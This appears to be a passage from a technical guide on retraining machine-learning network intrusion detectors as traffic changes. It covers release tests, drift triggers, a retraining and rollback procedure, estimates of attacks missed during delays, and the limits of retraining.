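The release test compared the old and new models on 32 labelled flows and accepted the new one only if it did better. This prevented most of the harm from an unnecessary update with too little data. When the new model had as much training data as the old one, the test had no benefit on average.

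If each label takes five minutes, labeling 512 flows per class would take 85 hours, and labeling 2,000 per class would take 333 hours. The release test uses only 32 flows, which would take less than three hours to label, but only 16 of them are attacks. If the new model had forgotten a family that made up a tenth of attacks, the test would include one or two examples of it, too few to reveal the problem.

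When the researchers repeated the experiment with identical flows kept out of both training and test data, larger training sets still improved results on changed traffic by 0.4 to 1.7 points. In 13 replays of real traffic in time order, releasing every update never did worse overall than never updating. An update can do harm, but leaving a model unchanged for too long is probably more dangerous.

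The choice of trigger matters too. Alqahtani (2024), in *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks*, tested an adaptive detector on DAPT 2020. F1 was about 0.98 with seven triggers based on the model's error rate, but 0.82 with a trigger based only on input distributions.

Error-based triggers need labels, though, and Alqahtani checked the random forest's accuracy on every incoming event, which requires a label for each one. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues gave two such triggers only eight labels per 128 flows. One of them, ADWIN, improved balanced accuracy by 0.7 points on CIC-IDS2017 but did not improve it on the other datasets. They used ADWIN's default settings, so tuning might have helped. A team that can label only a few events should test an error-based trigger at that label rate before relying on it.

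### A retraining loop

1. **Trigger.** Retrain on a fixed schedule, and sooner if analysts confirm a new attack or the input statistics stay high. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues required three alarms in a row, each above the 95th percentile of scores from normal windows. If windows were independent, unchanged traffic would do this by chance only once in 8,000 sets of three.
2. **Sampling.** Send analysts the most unfamiliar events, grouped by source, along with a random sample of events that the detector labelled benign. The random sample gives an estimate of what the detector misses, but a rough one. If 300 such events all prove harmless, up to 1% could still be attacks.
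3. **Labelling.** Use evidence from outside the traffic, such as login records. Record when each label became available, and don't let the model confirm its own labels for a new class.
4. **Retraining.** Combine the new examples with a stored set from every old attack family and from different periods of benign traffic. If a new attack has very few examples, synthetic ones may help, an approach that *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) combines with active learning. Refit any feature scaling and reset the alarm threshold. On ToN-IoT, reusing the old model's scaling turned a gain of 1.0 point into a loss of 5.0.
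5. **Testing before release.** Compare both models on recent traffic that neither trained on, at the same FPR. Check recall for each old family separately. Then run the new model silently beside the old one for a few days to see how many alarms it would raise.
6. **Rollback.** Store the old weights, preprocessing and threshold together so that the team can restore them at once. Decide before release what would justify going back, such as twice the usual number of false alarms.

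A model can improve quickly once examples enter its training data. In the firewall study, training on six more days of data probably fixed most of the errors on one harmless alert.

### Attacks missed while the team catches up

If a new attack produces $\lambda$ flows a day and the detector catches a share $r$ of them, the number missed over $T$ days is

$$M = \lambda(1-r)T$$

Suppose an attack produces 200 flows a day and the current model catches 25% of them. An analyst notices the attack on day 6, and the team has enough labels by day 9 and releases a new model on day 12. By then the detector has missed $200\times0.75\times12=1{,}800$ flows. The table shows how many of these misses different improvements would prevent.

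| Change | Flows missed by day 12 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,800 |
| Train, test and release in one day instead of three | 1,500 |
| Notice the attack on day 2 instead of day 6 | 1,200 |
| On day 7, add a rule that catches 90% of what the detector misses | 1,125 |

The figures in the second and third rows hold only if the new model catches everything after its release. In practice it won't, and at 95% recall it would still miss ten flows a day.

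Delays do more harm when an attack is spreading. If the attack starts at ten flows a day and doubles every two days, the detector misses about 1,140 flows in the 12 days. Cutting two days from anywhere in the process would roughly halve that number.

Retraining also never catches up completely. If two new attacks appear each month and it takes 12 days to deploy a detector trained on each one, the deployed detector has an average of 0.8 attacks it hasn't been trained on at any time.

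### Attacks that retraining can't cover

Retraining can't help against an attack that happens only once. If an intruder steals a database on day 1, a model released on day 12 is too late to prevent the theft, though it may recognise a similar one later. Retraining also can't help with attacks that nobody notices, because they go unlabelled or enter the training data as benign.

Other attacks leave too little evidence in the detector's input. More training examples won't help it tell a login with a stolen password from the real user's login, but a record that the user logged in from two countries within an hour might. A payload classifier can't learn from text beyond its input limit, and a network sensor can't read an encrypted request without the keys. Logs from the server or the affected computer may still show which command ran.

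Rules are the quickest protection when an attack has a clear, recognizable pattern. An analyst can write a rule, such as the one-line rule against path traversal, from a single example and test it on stored benign traffic the same day, while a model may need hundreds of labeled examples. The team should keep the rule after retraining, since a later update could make the model miss the attack again.
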